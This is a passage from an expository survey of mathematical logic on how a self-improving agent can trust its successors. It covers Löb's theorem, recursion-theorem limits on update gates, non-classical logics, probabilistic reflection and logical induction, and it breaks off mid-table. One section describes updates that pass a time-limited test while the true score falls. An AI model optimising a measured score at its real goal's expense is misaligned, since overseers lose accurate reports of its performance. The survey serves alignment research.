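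Artemov claims that selector proofs remove a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying artificial intelligence. For each particular text p, PA proves "if p is a proof of x, then x", so a parent can vouch for its successor's proof once it knows which proof the successor has found. Before that, the parent needs the single statement "for every p, if p is a proof of x, then x". This is □x → x, so Löb's theorem still applies.

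Selector proofs do not fix the lower standard of proof considered earlier, under which an agent acts once PA proves that an action is provably safe. To approve a successor that uses the same standard, even one proof at a time, a parent would have to rule out the successor ever finding a proof that PA is inconsistent, because the successor would then consider every action provably safe. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) shows that PA has no selector proof for the list of statements "n does not code a proof that PA is inconsistent".

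### What the recursion theorem rules out

An agent could also approve successors by a method other than proof, such as running tests or asking another program to review them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study any automatic gate that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. They ask whether such a gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

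In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program p scores 0. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a program q that uses its own code. When q runs, it runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0, so q is no improvement. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Every gate therefore makes one of these two mistakes.

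Weakening the requirement does not help. For instance, if the gate only has to find at least one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, the program that generates the list can contain the same trap. Randomness does not help either. If a randomized gate errs at most a third of the time, a deterministic program can simulate it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad case harder to find but does not eliminate it.

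These proofs use neither Löb's theorem nor the Löb conditions, and the gate need not reason in a formal theory. The recursion theorem allows self-reference in programs, as the diagonal lemma does in sentences, and q resembles K with acceptance in place of provability. An agent that escaped the Löbian obstacle would still face this limit.

However, the result does not imply the Löbian obstacle. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update, and one that misses some improvements might still approve an equal successor. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate that requires proofs in a fixed, sound system must miss infinitely many improvements. A computer can list every update that such a gate accepts, but no computer can list every real improvement, since that would require recognising every program that never outputs 1. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their basic result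 is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about which properties of programs a computer can decide, and that their main contribution is applying such tools to self-improvement.

The limit disappears if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps and the list of proposals is finite, because the gate can then run every proposal. The trap no longer works because q would have to run the gate, which takes more steps than q is allowed.

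But a program can still get worse through a series of updates that each pass such a test. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, but all too slowly to meet the time limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and stop solving another, while the rest stay slow. The measured score rises by 1 each time and the true score falls by 1. After five updates both scores are 5, and the gate has correctly approved each update, since each one raised the measured score. This happens even though the program does not refer to itself or try to deceive the gate.

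An agent whose goal has a fixed deadline can go wrong in the same way, since proofs about the goal don't cover what happens after the deadline. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically retesting with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks in this example. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the proposals adapt to the test schedule.

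## Changing the rules of inference

An agent can also keep ordinary arithmetic and the ordinary definition of proof but reason by different logical rules. Logicians have devised many such logics, usually so that a theory can contain a truth predicate for its own sentences. Since the proof of Löb's theorem closely resembles Curry's paradox about truth, a logic that blocks the paradox might also make self-trust possible. Of the logics in this section, only Weaver's logic of assertibility has a tiling result, and that result depends on numbers larger than every ordinary number.

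Intuitionistic logic is a natural first candidate, but Löb's proof still works in it. Intuitionistic logic accepts "x or y" only when we can establish one of the two, so it rejects the law of excluded middle, "x or not x", which Löb's proof does not use. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) writes the proof's main steps with implication and □ alone. Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, notes that intuitionistic logic contains contraction, and so does relevant logic, which requires the two halves of a conditional to be related.

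### Using □L only once

Line 9 of the proof of Löb's theorem is □L → (□L → □x), and contraction turns it into □L → □x. Without contraction, we need □L twice to get □x. If the agent trusts itself about x, meaning that it accepts □x → x, line 9 gives □L → (□L → x). Since L is equivalent to □L → x, this is equivalent to □L → L. We have therefore proved another instance of the soundness schema, which an agent with full self-trust accepts anyway, rather than x.

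Dropping contraction also blocks the five-line derivation of a contradiction from the soundness schema in weak arithmetics. That derivation uses a sentence K equivalent to "K is not provable". If □K holds, the schema gives K, and K implies ¬□K. This yields □K → (□K → 0 = 1), and we need contraction to conclude that K is not provable.

Research on truth predicates shows that changing the rules of inference can work. Naive truth is the principle that x and "x is true" are always interchangeable. *Non-contractive logics, paradoxes, and multiplicative quantifiers* (Nicolai, Piazza and Tesi, 2022) studies this principle in affine logic, where an argument may use each assumption at most once. It builds on Grišin's 1982 proof that a theory in which every property defines a set is consistent in this logic.

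Their consistency proof shows that we can remove the lemmas from any derivation, which is enough because a derivation without lemmas cannot end in a contradiction. In ordinary logic, a derivation may use a lemma twice, and removing the lemma then means copying its proof. With naive truth, this copying may never end. Affine logic lets a derivation use each lemma at most once, so nothing needs copying and the process stops.

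However, a parent needs to trust proofs, and this is harder to achieve than having a truth predicate. One difficulty comes from arithmetic. In Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic, sentences have values from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The value of x → y is 1 if y is at least as true as x, and otherwise it is 1 minus the difference between their values. If x has value 0.5 and y has value 0, then x → y has value 0.5 but x → (x → y) has value 1, so contraction fails.

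But Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, proved that PA formulated in this logic collapses into classical PA. Its equations can only be true or false, and so can the sentences built from them. When □ means provability, □L is one of these sentences, so contraction holds for □L and Löb's theorem holds again.

We could make □ a new symbol instead of defining it in arithmetic, but then the results depend on the rules we give it. Nicolai and colleagues strengthen a result by Cantini and derive Löb's formula, □(□x → x) → □x, without contraction. They use a rule that combines necessitation with provable provability: if x follows from L and □L, then □x follows from □L. The rule needs only one □L to cover both premises, so it brings back the contraction that the logic had removed. Adding the soundness schema would make every sentence provable.

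A weaker rule would avoid this, but it would be strange for proofs, because relying on a proof does not use it up. Linear logic, a close relative of affine logic, has an operator "!" that marks assumptions as reusable. Nicolai and colleagues show that naive truth becomes inconsistent once it applies to sentences containing this operator. If □ behaves like "!", the paradox returns.

### Truth and arithmetic without contraction

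In *Truth without contra(di)ction* (2011), Elia Zardini also keeps naive truth by rejecting contraction. Zardini treats "for every n, A(n)" as an infinite conjunction that supplies every instance at once. This causes a problem when A does not mention n, because "for every n, A" then supplies infinitely many copies of A. Nicolai and colleagues show that such a quantifier works like "!" and is strong enough to recover classical logic. In *IKTω and Łukasiewicz-models* (2020), Fjellstad and Olsen found that Zardini's theory is inconsistent.

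Łukasiewicz's logic does better because it can give the sentence k, "If k is true, then Santa Claus exists", the value 0.5. In this logic, a conditional whose antecedent has value 0.5 and whose consequent has value 0 also has value 0.5. The three values 0, 0.5 and 1 are not enough in general. The sentence "If this sentence is true, then if it is true, Santa Claus exists" would need the value 2/3. Bacon explains that for any finite set of values, a longer sentence of this kind needs a value outside the set.

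Bacon credits *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic* (2000) with showing that we can consistently add naive truth to PA if we allow all the truth values from 0 to 1. But Restall showed that the resulting theory is ω-inconsistent. Bacon derives this from a sentence J: "for some n, using J n times leads to a contradiction".

Suppose J has value 0.9. Then "J leads to a contradiction" has value 0.1, "using J twice leads to a contradiction" has value 0.2, and with ten uses the value reaches 1, so J must have value 1. But if J has value 1, the value stays at 0 however many times J is used, so J must have value 0. No value works if n, the number of uses, ranges over the ordinary numbers. The theory proves J, yet for each particular n, the claim that n uses of J lead to a contradiction would itself lead to a contradiction. The agents in the procrastination paradox make the same kind of mistake.

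Bacon traces the problem to a rule that leads from "if x, then some n has property P" to "for some n, if x, then n has property P". He finds two fairly strong logics without this rule, but does not show that either can combine naive truth with the ordinary numbers. The logics that can support naive truth have much weaker conditionals. Sets raise a similar difficulty. According to *On arithmetic in the Cantor-Łukasiewicz fuzzy set theory* (2005), a theory in which every property defines a set is consistent in Łukasiewicz's logic, but becomes inconsistent if we add natural numbers with a simple form of induction. An agent without induction could prove little about what a program does over many steps.

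### Where approval uses contraction

We can test these logics on the argument a parent A1 would use to approve an equal successor A0, though the logicians were not writing about successors. Let a mean that A0 takes a certain action, and let C mean "G or no change".

| Step | Sentence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a → □(a → C) | A0's program |
| 2 | □(a → C) → (a → C) | the soundness schema |
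| 3 | a → (a → C) | joining steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | a → C | contraction on a |
| 5 | C | excluded middle: A0 either acts or does nothing, and doing nothing changes nothing |

Step 5 is not a serious problem for intuitionistic logic. If A0 must decide within a fixed time, a calculation can settle whether it acts, and intuitionistic arithmetic accepts excluded middle for such questions.

Step 4 is a serious problem for logics without contraction because A1 uses a twice, first to infer that A0 has a proof and then to apply what A0 has proved. We could allow contraction for sentences about actions and forbid it only for sentences that begin with □, but a can be equivalent to a sentence that begins with □. If A0 searches without a time limit and takes the action exactly when it finds a proof of a → C, then a is equivalent to □(a → C). If we write M for a → C, then M is equivalent to □M → C, so M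 is the sentence L from Löb's proof, with C in place of x.

Contraction on a is therefore the same step as contraction on □L. If T allows it, T proves M at step 4. By necessitation T proves □M, so it proves that A0 acts and that C is true. This happens whatever C is, even if the action is to open the door and C means that the door stays shut. If T does not allow contraction on a, it avoids this problem, but A1 can no longer approve A0.

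The same collapse does not necessarily follow if A0's choice depends on more than finding a proof. A tiling result would still need a theory that includes useful arithmetic, allows contraction for actions, and has a believable notion of proof without contraction. None of the theories above provides all three.

### Tolerating contradictions

Paraconsistent logics reject explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every sentence. A theory in such a logic could include the soundness schema, prove the resulting contradiction, and still leave most sentences unproved.

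Rejecting explosion is not enough to stop Curry's argument, which does not use negation. The argument relies on contraction and on modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and A → B. Graham Priest, in Inference, considers contraction the more dubious of the two but suspects that arithmetic without it would lose many standard results. He finds rejecting modus ponens more promising. In ordinary mathematics, A → B means "not A, or B". If A is both true and false, A → B is true even when B is simply false, so A and A → B no longer guarantee B.

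Priest describes paraconsistent arithmetics that prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic and every instance of the soundness schema. They also prove both Gödel's sentence K and its negation. Whether they prove Henkin's sentence is an open question.

A parent that reasons in one of these arithmetics has the trust it wanted at step 2 of the approval argument, but cannot use it freely. Step 3 joins two conditionals through the sentence □(a → C), and this inference can fail if that sentence is both true and false. Even if A1 proves a → C, it cannot rely on modus ponens to get from A0's action to C.

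The trust is also mistaken. Since the theory proves K, some number codes a proof of K. K implies that no number does, so K is false in the standard model. The theory also proves "If K is provable, then K", which is false there because K is provable but false.

K is a Π1 statement, like "the door stays shut forever", and a consistent theory that contains PA never proves a false Π1 statement. An agent that replaced PA with one of these arithmetics would gain the soundness schema but lose this guarantee. The agent could refuse to act whenever it also proved the action unsafe, but a parent would then have to know what its successor will fail to prove.

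A truth predicate does not remove the difficulty. In *Inconsistency, paraconsistency and ω-inconsistency*, Da Ré (2018) examines two theories of truth that tolerate contradictions and keep the standard model of arithmetic, and finds that both are ω-inconsistent.

### Weaver's logic of assertibility

Weaver does not try to prove that whatever an agent proves is true. He lets the agent prove that it is assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, and then changes the agent's rule of action to match. We can write As(x) for "x is assertible". Its axioms are:

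- As(x and y) holds exactly when As(x) and As(y) both hold, and As(x or y) holds exactly when at least one of them does.
- "For every n, P(n)" is assertible exactly when P(n) is assertible for every n. If P(n) is assertible for some n, so is "for some n, P(n)".
- If As(x → y) and As(x), then As(y).
- Capture: x → As(x).

Weaver uses intuitionistic logic and reads capture constructively, to mean that we can turn any proof of x into a proof that x is assertible, rather than that we can justify every truth, which would be absurd. He leaves out the converse, As(x) → x, which he calls release. Release would guarantee that everything assertible is true, including statements whose justification relies on release itself.

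Consider a sentence N that is equivalent to "N is not assertible". If N holds, it is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible. So N is false, and by capture "not N" is assertible. This is not yet a contradiction, but release would let us prove that N is not assertible, and N would follow. Excluded middle would let us prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver therefore needs to do without both release and excluded middle.

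Löb's theorem still applies to Weaver's system, because capture supplies necessitation and the counterpart of provable provability, and the third axiom is distribution. If the system proves As(x) → x, it also proves x. In particular, if it is consistent, it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

The system can nevertheless prove that all its theorems are assertible, because Weaver adds an axiom stating that every other axiom is assertible. Capture makes the new axiom assertible too. The system then proves by induction on the length of a derivation that each line is assertible, because its rules preserve assertibility. It can also prove that its consistency is assertible. The two-case argument from Weaver's puzzle shows that, for every number g, "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and the axiom for "every" makes the general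 statement assertible.

To make use of this, Weaver introduces the box rule, which allows an agent to act on As(x) whenever it may act on x. A machine whose assistant reports a proof of x can now act without checking the proof. An agent can also act after proving "x is true or x is provable" without knowing which, because x is assertible in either case. Weaver proves that if the base theory is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible, so the rule is safe for arithmetical claims. Adding further layers, such as "it is assertible that x is assertible", does not change this.

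Trusting an assistant's report is easier than approving a successor that acts on its own. Weaver's simplest proposal is to forbid the successor from acting, so that it only searches for proofs and the first agent decides how to use them. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its program it may rewrite. Forbidding the successor from acting gives up the kind of delegation that tiling is about, because the successor never makes a decision.

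For successors that do act, Weaver offers a construction with numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each one greater than the next. Call G 1-assertible if it is assertible, 2-assertible if it is assertible that G is assertible, and so on. All the agents use the same theory. Agent M₁ takes an action only after proving that, if it does so, G will be κ₁-assertible. M₂ has the same rule with κ₂. If M₁ can prove that M₂ will take some action, it can approve M₂ as follows:

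1. M₂ will have proved "if M₂ takes this action, G is κ₂-assertible".
2. Whatever the theory proves is assertible, so this conditional is assertible.
3. M₂ takes the action, so by capture it is assertible that M₂ takes it.
4. It is therefore assertible that G is κ₂-assertible. Since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, G is κ₁-assertible.

M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way, and the sequence can continue indefinitely. This is a tiling result, although Weaver assumes rather than proves that his theorems about assertibility carry over to the theory with the new numbers. The agents' standards differ slightly, but Weaver regards them as effectively equivalent because the theory does not fix the value of any κ.

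The κs can't be ordinary numbers. If κ₁ were 3, κ₄ would be 0 and there would be no κ₅. Adding the κs to a consistent base theory keeps it consistent, because each derivation mentions only finitely many of them. But κ₁ has to be larger than every ordinary number. Parametric polymorphism also uses an unspecified κ, but its theory is sound for every ordinary value of κ. Weaver admits that his solution is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard one.

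The button problem shows the drawback of this approach. M₂ can always press the button if it finds nothing better, so M₁ can prove that M₂ will take some action, and can leave the button to M₂. M₂ can leave it to M₃ for the same reason. If every agent prefers leaving the button to the next one over pressing it, nobody presses it. M₁ has proved only that a press is κ₁-assertible. Weaver's protection against false conclusions covers any ordinary number of layers, but it does not cover κ₁, which is not an ordinary number.

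### Löb-safe logics of knowledge and belief

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, by Seth Ahrenbach, starts from the logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to describe what agents know and believe. Kx means that the agent knows x, and Bx that it believes x. Three standard logics combine distribution and necessitation with the following principles:

| Logic | Introspection | Accuracy |
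|---|---|---|
| S5, for knowledge | If the agent does not know x, it knows that it does not | Whatever the agent knows is true |
| S4, for knowledge | If the agent knows x, it knows that it knows x | Whatever the agent knows is true |
| KD45, for belief | The agent knows its own mind in both ways, with "believes" for "knows" | The agent never believes a contradiction |

Positive introspection is the principle that an agent who knows x also knows that it knows x. It has the same form as provable provability. S5 does not list it as an axiom, but S5's axioms imply it. All three logics therefore satisfy the Löb conditions. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents must also allow self-referential sentences, in which case Löb's theorem applies.

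In S5 and S4, the agent knows that Kx → x for every x, so by Löb's theorem it knows every x, and every x is true. In KD45, the agent believes that it does not believe 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1, which the logic forbids. A system by Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief implies that the agent believes all its beliefs are true, so with self-reference the agent believes everything.

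Ahrenbach's two new logics both give up positive introspection. They keep the axiom that knowledge is true, the axiom that beliefs are consistent, and the axiom that an agent believes what it knows. Each adds a weaker link between belief and knowledge:

- **Reasonable Belief.** If the agent believes x, it does not believe that it fails to know x.
- **Supported Belief.** If the agent believes x, it does not know that it fails to know x.

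The second condition is weaker, because an agent that knows it doesn't know x also believes it doesn't know x. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger condition that an agent that believes x also believes it knows x, because that would bring back positive introspection for belief.

Both logics appear to preserve much of the agent's self-trust. The agent knows that whatever it knows is true, although it need not think that all its beliefs are. But this trust fails for the self-referential sentences that the logics were meant to handle. Montague's theorem needs only necessitation and Kx → x, and both logics keep these for knowledge, so a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence" produces a contradiction in both. Ahrenbach defines a logic as Löb-safe if it avoids the conditions for Löb's theorem, but this does not rule out Montague's argument. His diagrams of worlds and arrows show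 that the logics are consistent only when no such sentence is present.

The axioms that concern only belief are safer. Friedman and Sheard's consistent theory of truth has a predicate that satisfies necessitation, distribution and consistency, even with self-reference, so a belief predicate can satisfy them too. An agent with such a belief predicate can trust itself about any particular calculation, by the earlier argument from consistency to truth.

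But these axioms do not specify how the agent forms its beliefs. If a proof-based agent believes exactly what its theory T proves, then B is □, and T proves positive introspection whether or not we list it as an axiom. By Gödel's second theorem, T then cannot prove that the agent's beliefs are consistent. Neither logic describes actions or successors, so there is no tiling result. Ahrenbach also leaves open whether agents based on these logics would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

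## Self-trust for agents with probabilistic beliefs

Few agents can wait for a proof before they act. If an agent acts on beliefs that are only probable, the proof of Löb's theorem no longer works. Demski points out in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* that this removes the Löbian obstacle to self-trust, but also removes the argument that two FairBots will cooperate.

### Löb's proof with a threshold

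Let Pr(x) be the agent's probability for x, written in the language of T so that T can prove statements about it. For a threshold p, □ₚx now means Pr(x) ≥ p. We assume that whatever T proves has probability 1, and that T can prove the ordinary rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of x and ¬x add to 1, and a sentence is never more probable than one that follows from it.

Distribution, the condition that lets an agent infer y from its beliefs in x and x → y, fails first. Suppose we draw one of ten numbered tickets. Let x be "the ticket is not number 1" and y be "the ticket is neither number 1 nor number 2". Then x has probability 0.9, and so does x → y, which is false only for ticket 2. But y has probability 0.8. This is the lowest probability y can have when x and x → y each have probability 0.9, because y is false only if at least one of them is false, and each is false with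 probability 0.1. In general, if x and x → y are both believed at the threshold probability p, y is only guaranteed a probability of at least 2p − 1.

In Löb's proof, the sentence L is equivalent to "if □ₚL, then x". Suppose p = 0.9 and L has probability 0.9. The conditional □ₚL → x then also has probability 0.9, because T proves the two equivalent. To reach x, the agent also has to believe □ₚL. If it gives □ₚL a probability of only 0.9, then the probability of x is only guaranteed to be at least 0.8. The proof requires 0.9 here, because the theorem's assumption is now □ₚx → x.

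The loss would not occur if the agent were certain of □ₚL whenever □ₚL is true. Then x would have probability 0.9, and the rest of Löb's proof would work as before. So the theorem depends on how accurately the agent knows its own probabilities.

Suppose the agent knows its own probabilities to within one hundredth, so that if Pr(L) is at least 0.96, it is certain that Pr(L) is at least 0.95. To leave room for error, we can make L equivalent to "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then x". If Pr(L) is at least 0.96, x has probability at least 0.96, and the assumption gives x. T has therefore proved "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.96, then x". To prove L, it would need the same conditional with 0.95. A smaller margin of error brings the two numbers closer, but the proof works only if they are equal.

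### A counterexample

A short example shows that no other proof of Löb's theorem can work for probabilities either. T proves that 0 and 1 differ, and therefore that 0 = 1 has probability 0. So it refutes □ₚ(0 = 1) for every threshold p above 0. A conditional with a false first half is true, so T proves □ₚ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If Löb's theorem held for □ₚ, T would then prove 0 = 1. The theorem therefore fails for □ₚ in any consistent theory that follows the rules above.

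T cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable in T, but an agent with probabilistic beliefs knows that it does not believe 0 = 1. The agent is certain that 0 ≠ 1, so the rules of probability require it to give 0 = 1 a probability of zero.

Certain self-knowledge would have made Löb's proof work, so the counterexample also shows that this agent cannot have it. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, prove this for probability 1. They add to a basic theory of self-referential probability the axiom "if x has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that x has probability 1", and derive a contradiction from a sentence K′ equivalent to "K′ does not have probability 1":

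1. Suppose K′ has probability 1. By the new axiom, the agent is certain that K′ has probability 1.
2. But if K′ has probability 1, then K′ is false. The agent is therefore certain that K′ is false, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So K′ does not have probability 1, which means that K′ is true.
4. The theory has now proved K′, so K′ has probability 1 after all.

The obstacle also returns when the agent reasons about proofs. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension S of their theory can prove "whatever S proves has probability 1", although each theorem of S does have probability 1. If S could prove this, it would prove that if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 has probability 1. But S proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so it would also prove that S does not prove 0 = 1. S would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. A parent with these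 beliefs still can't prove that it would be certain of everything an equal successor proves.

### The probabilistic reflection principle

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result on how closely an agent can know its own probabilities if it cannot know them exactly. The result, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz, came out of a workshop on logic, probability and reflection. MIRI described the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

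We now have to distinguish the probability P(x) that the agent actually gives to x from the symbol Pr(x) that the agent's language uses for it. P is coherent if we can distribute a total weight of 1 over the models of T so that P(x) is the weight of the models in which x is true. The reflection principle applies to every sentence x, including sentences that mention Pr, and to all fractions a and b:

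if a < P(x) < b, then P(a < Pr(x) < b) = 1

If the agent gives x the probability 0.62, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201. But the principle does not require the agent to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.62.

A version of the liar shows why this matters. Let G be equivalent to "G has probability less than 0.4".

- If P(G) were 0.3, the agent would be certain that Pr(G) is less than 0.4. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
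- If P(G) were 0.5, the agent would be certain that Pr(G) is more than 0.4, and P(G) would be 0.
- P(G) can be 0.4. The agent is then certain that Pr(G) is extremely close to 0.4, but gives a probability of 0.4 to its being slightly less.

If the principle used ≤ instead of <, no assignment could satisfy it. We could set both a and b to 0.4, and the agent would be certain that Pr(G) is exactly 0.4. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

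The existence proof also depends on the interval being open. The proof treats every coherent assignment as a point in a space with one dimension for each sentence. For each assignment P, it collects the coherent assignments that are certain of all the true statements a < Pr(x) < b about P. We want a P that belongs to its own collection. A general form of Kakutani's fixed point theorem guarantees one if the collections meet certain conditions. One condition is that if a sequence of assignments approaches P, and we pick a member of each one's collection so that these members approach Q, then Q belongs to P's collection. Open intervals ensure this, because if P(x) lies strictly between a and b, so does every probability close enough to P(x). With closed intervals the condition can fail, because the numbers 0.41, 0.401, 0.4001 and so on all lie outside the interval from 0.3 to 0.4, but their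 limit lies inside it.

The fixed point theorem shows that a suitable P exists but not how to find one, and no algorithm can compute one. P assigns probability 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every sentence T refutes, so a program that computed P to within 0.1 could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do that if T is consistent and contains PA.

Christiano also asked whether P could be defined in the original language, without the extra symbol, and be reflective about that definition. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* takes up this question, again using Kakutani's theorem. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right probability, although nobody can tell from the guesses so far how close they are.

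### Certainty about false sentences

If we raise the number in G from 0.4 to 1, G becomes equivalent to "G has probability less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) must be 1. But then G is false, so the agent is certain of a false sentence.

The agent is certain that Pr(G) is less than 1, and for each ordinary positive integer n it is also certain that Pr(G) is more than 1 − 1/n. No real number satisfies all these conditions. P therefore puts all its weight on non-standard models, in which Pr(G) can fall short of 1 by less than any positive real number. The theories T−n had the same defect.

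An agent like this satisfies the reflection principle but cannot believe that it does. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* explains that P can be certain that Pr is coherent. But when the reflection principle is written in the agent's own language, as a claim about Pr, P must give probability 0 to the claim that Pr both is coherent and obeys the principle. If Pr had both properties, the argument above would show that Pr(G) is 1, which would make G false, but the agent is certain of G. A parent that used Pr to describe an equal successor would therefore be certain that the successor lacks at least one of the two properties, even though the parent has both.

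In the button problem, this defect leads to a bad decision. Fallenstein's 2014 version of the procrastination paradox targeted Christiano's logic. Let B(n) again mean that some agent presses the button at step n or later. The agent at step n presses if Pr(B(n + 1)) is less than 0.9, and otherwise leaves the button to its successors.

Suppose that P(B(n + 1)) were less than 0.9 for some n. B(n + 2) implies B(n + 1), so P(B(n + 2)) would also be less than 0.9. By the reflection principle, P would assign probability 1 to this inequality, and therefore to the agent at step n + 1 pressing the button. But then P(B(n + 1)) would be 1, which contradicts the assumption. So P(B(n + 1)) is at least 0.9 for every n, and no agent presses the button. The same argument works for any threshold above 0 and up to 1.

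*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a version for programs. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the probability that a program produces a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Each agent must press if the probability of a later press is less than 1, and may press or not if it is 1. By the same reasoning as before, the only consistent answer is that, at every step, a press is certain to happen then or later. But this answer leaves every agent free not to press, so it is consistent for nobody to press.

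### Trusting one's later beliefs

The reflection principle guarantees one kind of self-trust. For every sentence x, the agent gives □ₚx → x a probability of at least p. If P(x) is at least p, so is the probability of the conditional, because x implies it. If P(x) is less than p, the agent is certain that □ₚx is false, so it is certain of the conditional. Löb's equivalence between trust in x and belief in x no longer holds. This fits Demski's example of a person who thinks their judgement about the weather is accurate and also thinks rain is unlikely.

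But this trust is trivial when P(x) is low. A forecaster who gives rain a 10 per cent chance can accept "if I now think rain is at least 90 per cent likely, it will rain" because she knows she doesn't think rain is that likely. A parent needs to trust beliefs it does not yet know about.

Suppose that on Monday the forecaster gives rain on Saturday a probability of 0.3, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her probability on Friday will be above 0.9. If she trusts her Friday judgement, she should give at least 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the combination "it rains, and on Friday I gave rain more than 0.9". This requirement constrains her Monday beliefs, but she can meet it and still think rain is unlikely.

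Logical induction, which researchers at MIRI introduced in 2016, gives agents this kind of trust in their own later beliefs about mathematics. The agent's probability for a sentence x on day n is a market price Pₙ(x), between 0 and 1, for a share that is worth 1 if x is true and 0 if it is false. A theorem prover reveals more theorems of T each day. Traders follow fixed strategies that run in polynomial time. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. We value the traders' holdings by what the theorem prover has shown so far, so a trader can't profit from sentences that stay undecided merely by holding shares in them.

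Unlike Christiano's P, a logical inductor is computable, though the algorithm is far too slow to use. It considers more and more traders, and each day sets prices, which are its beliefs, so that the traders' combined strategy makes almost no profit. If a quick strategy could spot a pattern that predicts which sentences turn out true, a trader could use it to make money, so the prices have to reflect the pattern even before the theorem prover reaches the individual cases.

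The self-trust theorem concerns a sequence of sentences x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, one for each day, which a program can write out quickly. For each day n, choose a later day m. Let H be 1 if the price Pₘ(xₙ) is above p and 0 if it is not. Write Eₙ for what the agent expects on day n, and count xₙ as 1 if true and 0 if false. The theorem states:

Eₙ[xₙ × H] ≳ p × Eₙ[H]

The sign ≳ means that if the left side is smaller, the shortfall shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Where Eₙ[H] is not close to 0, we can divide by it to get the condition we set for the forecaster: if the agent assumes that it will later find xₙ more than p likely, it already considers xₙ at least about p likely on that assumption.

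The rule holds because a market that kept breaking it would give a trader unlimited profits. Suppose p is 0.9, a share in H costs 0.50 today, and a share in xₙ × H costs only 0.40. A trader buys one share in xₙ × H for 0.40 and sells 0.9 of a share in H for 0.45, keeping 0.05. If H turns out to be 0, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 0.05. If H turns out to be 1, the trader owes 0.9. But the share in xₙ × H is now worth the same as a share in xₙ, whose price on day m is above 0.9, so the trader can sell it, cover the debt and still keep the 0.05.

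The full theorem softens H so that it rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. Self-referential sentences make this necessary. Let xₙ be "on day m, the price of xₙ will not be above 0.9". Its price settles very close to 0.9, but if the price on day m is even slightly above 0.9, xₙ is false. With a sharp cut-off, the agent would have to trust its later self exactly when that later self is wrong. The softened H gives this case almost no weight. Like the open interval in the reflection principle, it makes the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs slightly imprecise.

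The theorem guarantees only that errors shrink eventually, which leaves out much of what an agent needs in order to act. For the first million days, the agent may badly misjudge how much to trust its later self, and it has no way to tell whether today is late enough to rely on the theorem when deciding whether to rewrite itself.

The theorem also concerns only beliefs, and does not guarantee that the later agent will use them well or keep the same goal. Even the agent's beliefs are poorly constrained when they are about actions it does not take. Suppose the agent believes that taking the ten dollars would probably leave it with nothing, so it always takes the five. A bet on what happens if it takes the ten never pays out, so no trader gains by correcting the price. The five-and-ten problem can therefore arise again in a market whose prices satisfy the theorem.

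The theorem covers an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, after more calculation. Trust in a successor that has a different design, or that has seen things its parent has not, needs a further argument. The theorem also does not rule out procrastination. If nobody ever presses the button, "somebody will press it" is false, but T may never refute it, in which case a trader who bets against it never collects. The tiling theorems for expected utility maximisers have to add assumptions about actions and successors to fill these gaps.

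Another proposal is that a heuristic estimator could trust itself without meeting the Löbian obstacle. Such an estimator would be an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and any arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It would treat two facts as independent until an argument showed a connection, and revise its guess as it received more arguments. To trust itself, it would have to expect its later revisions to average out to zero. This does not commit it to the truth of everything it concludes, so Löb's theorem might not apply. The proposal is unproved, since it depends on an estimator with all the desired properties.

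### Payor's lemma with probabilities

Without Löb's theorem, mutual cooperation is also no longer guaranteed. For example, if two versions of FairBot each cooperate exactly when they assign a probability of at least 0.9 to the other's cooperation, they could consistently both be certain of cooperation and cooperate, or both be certain of defection and defect. When FairBot uses proofs instead of probabilities, Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection.

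Payor's lemma, which led to cooperation among three households by a shorter route, carries over to probabilities. If T proves □ₚ(□ₚx → x) → x, then T proves x. Demski's proof follows the original line by line:

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
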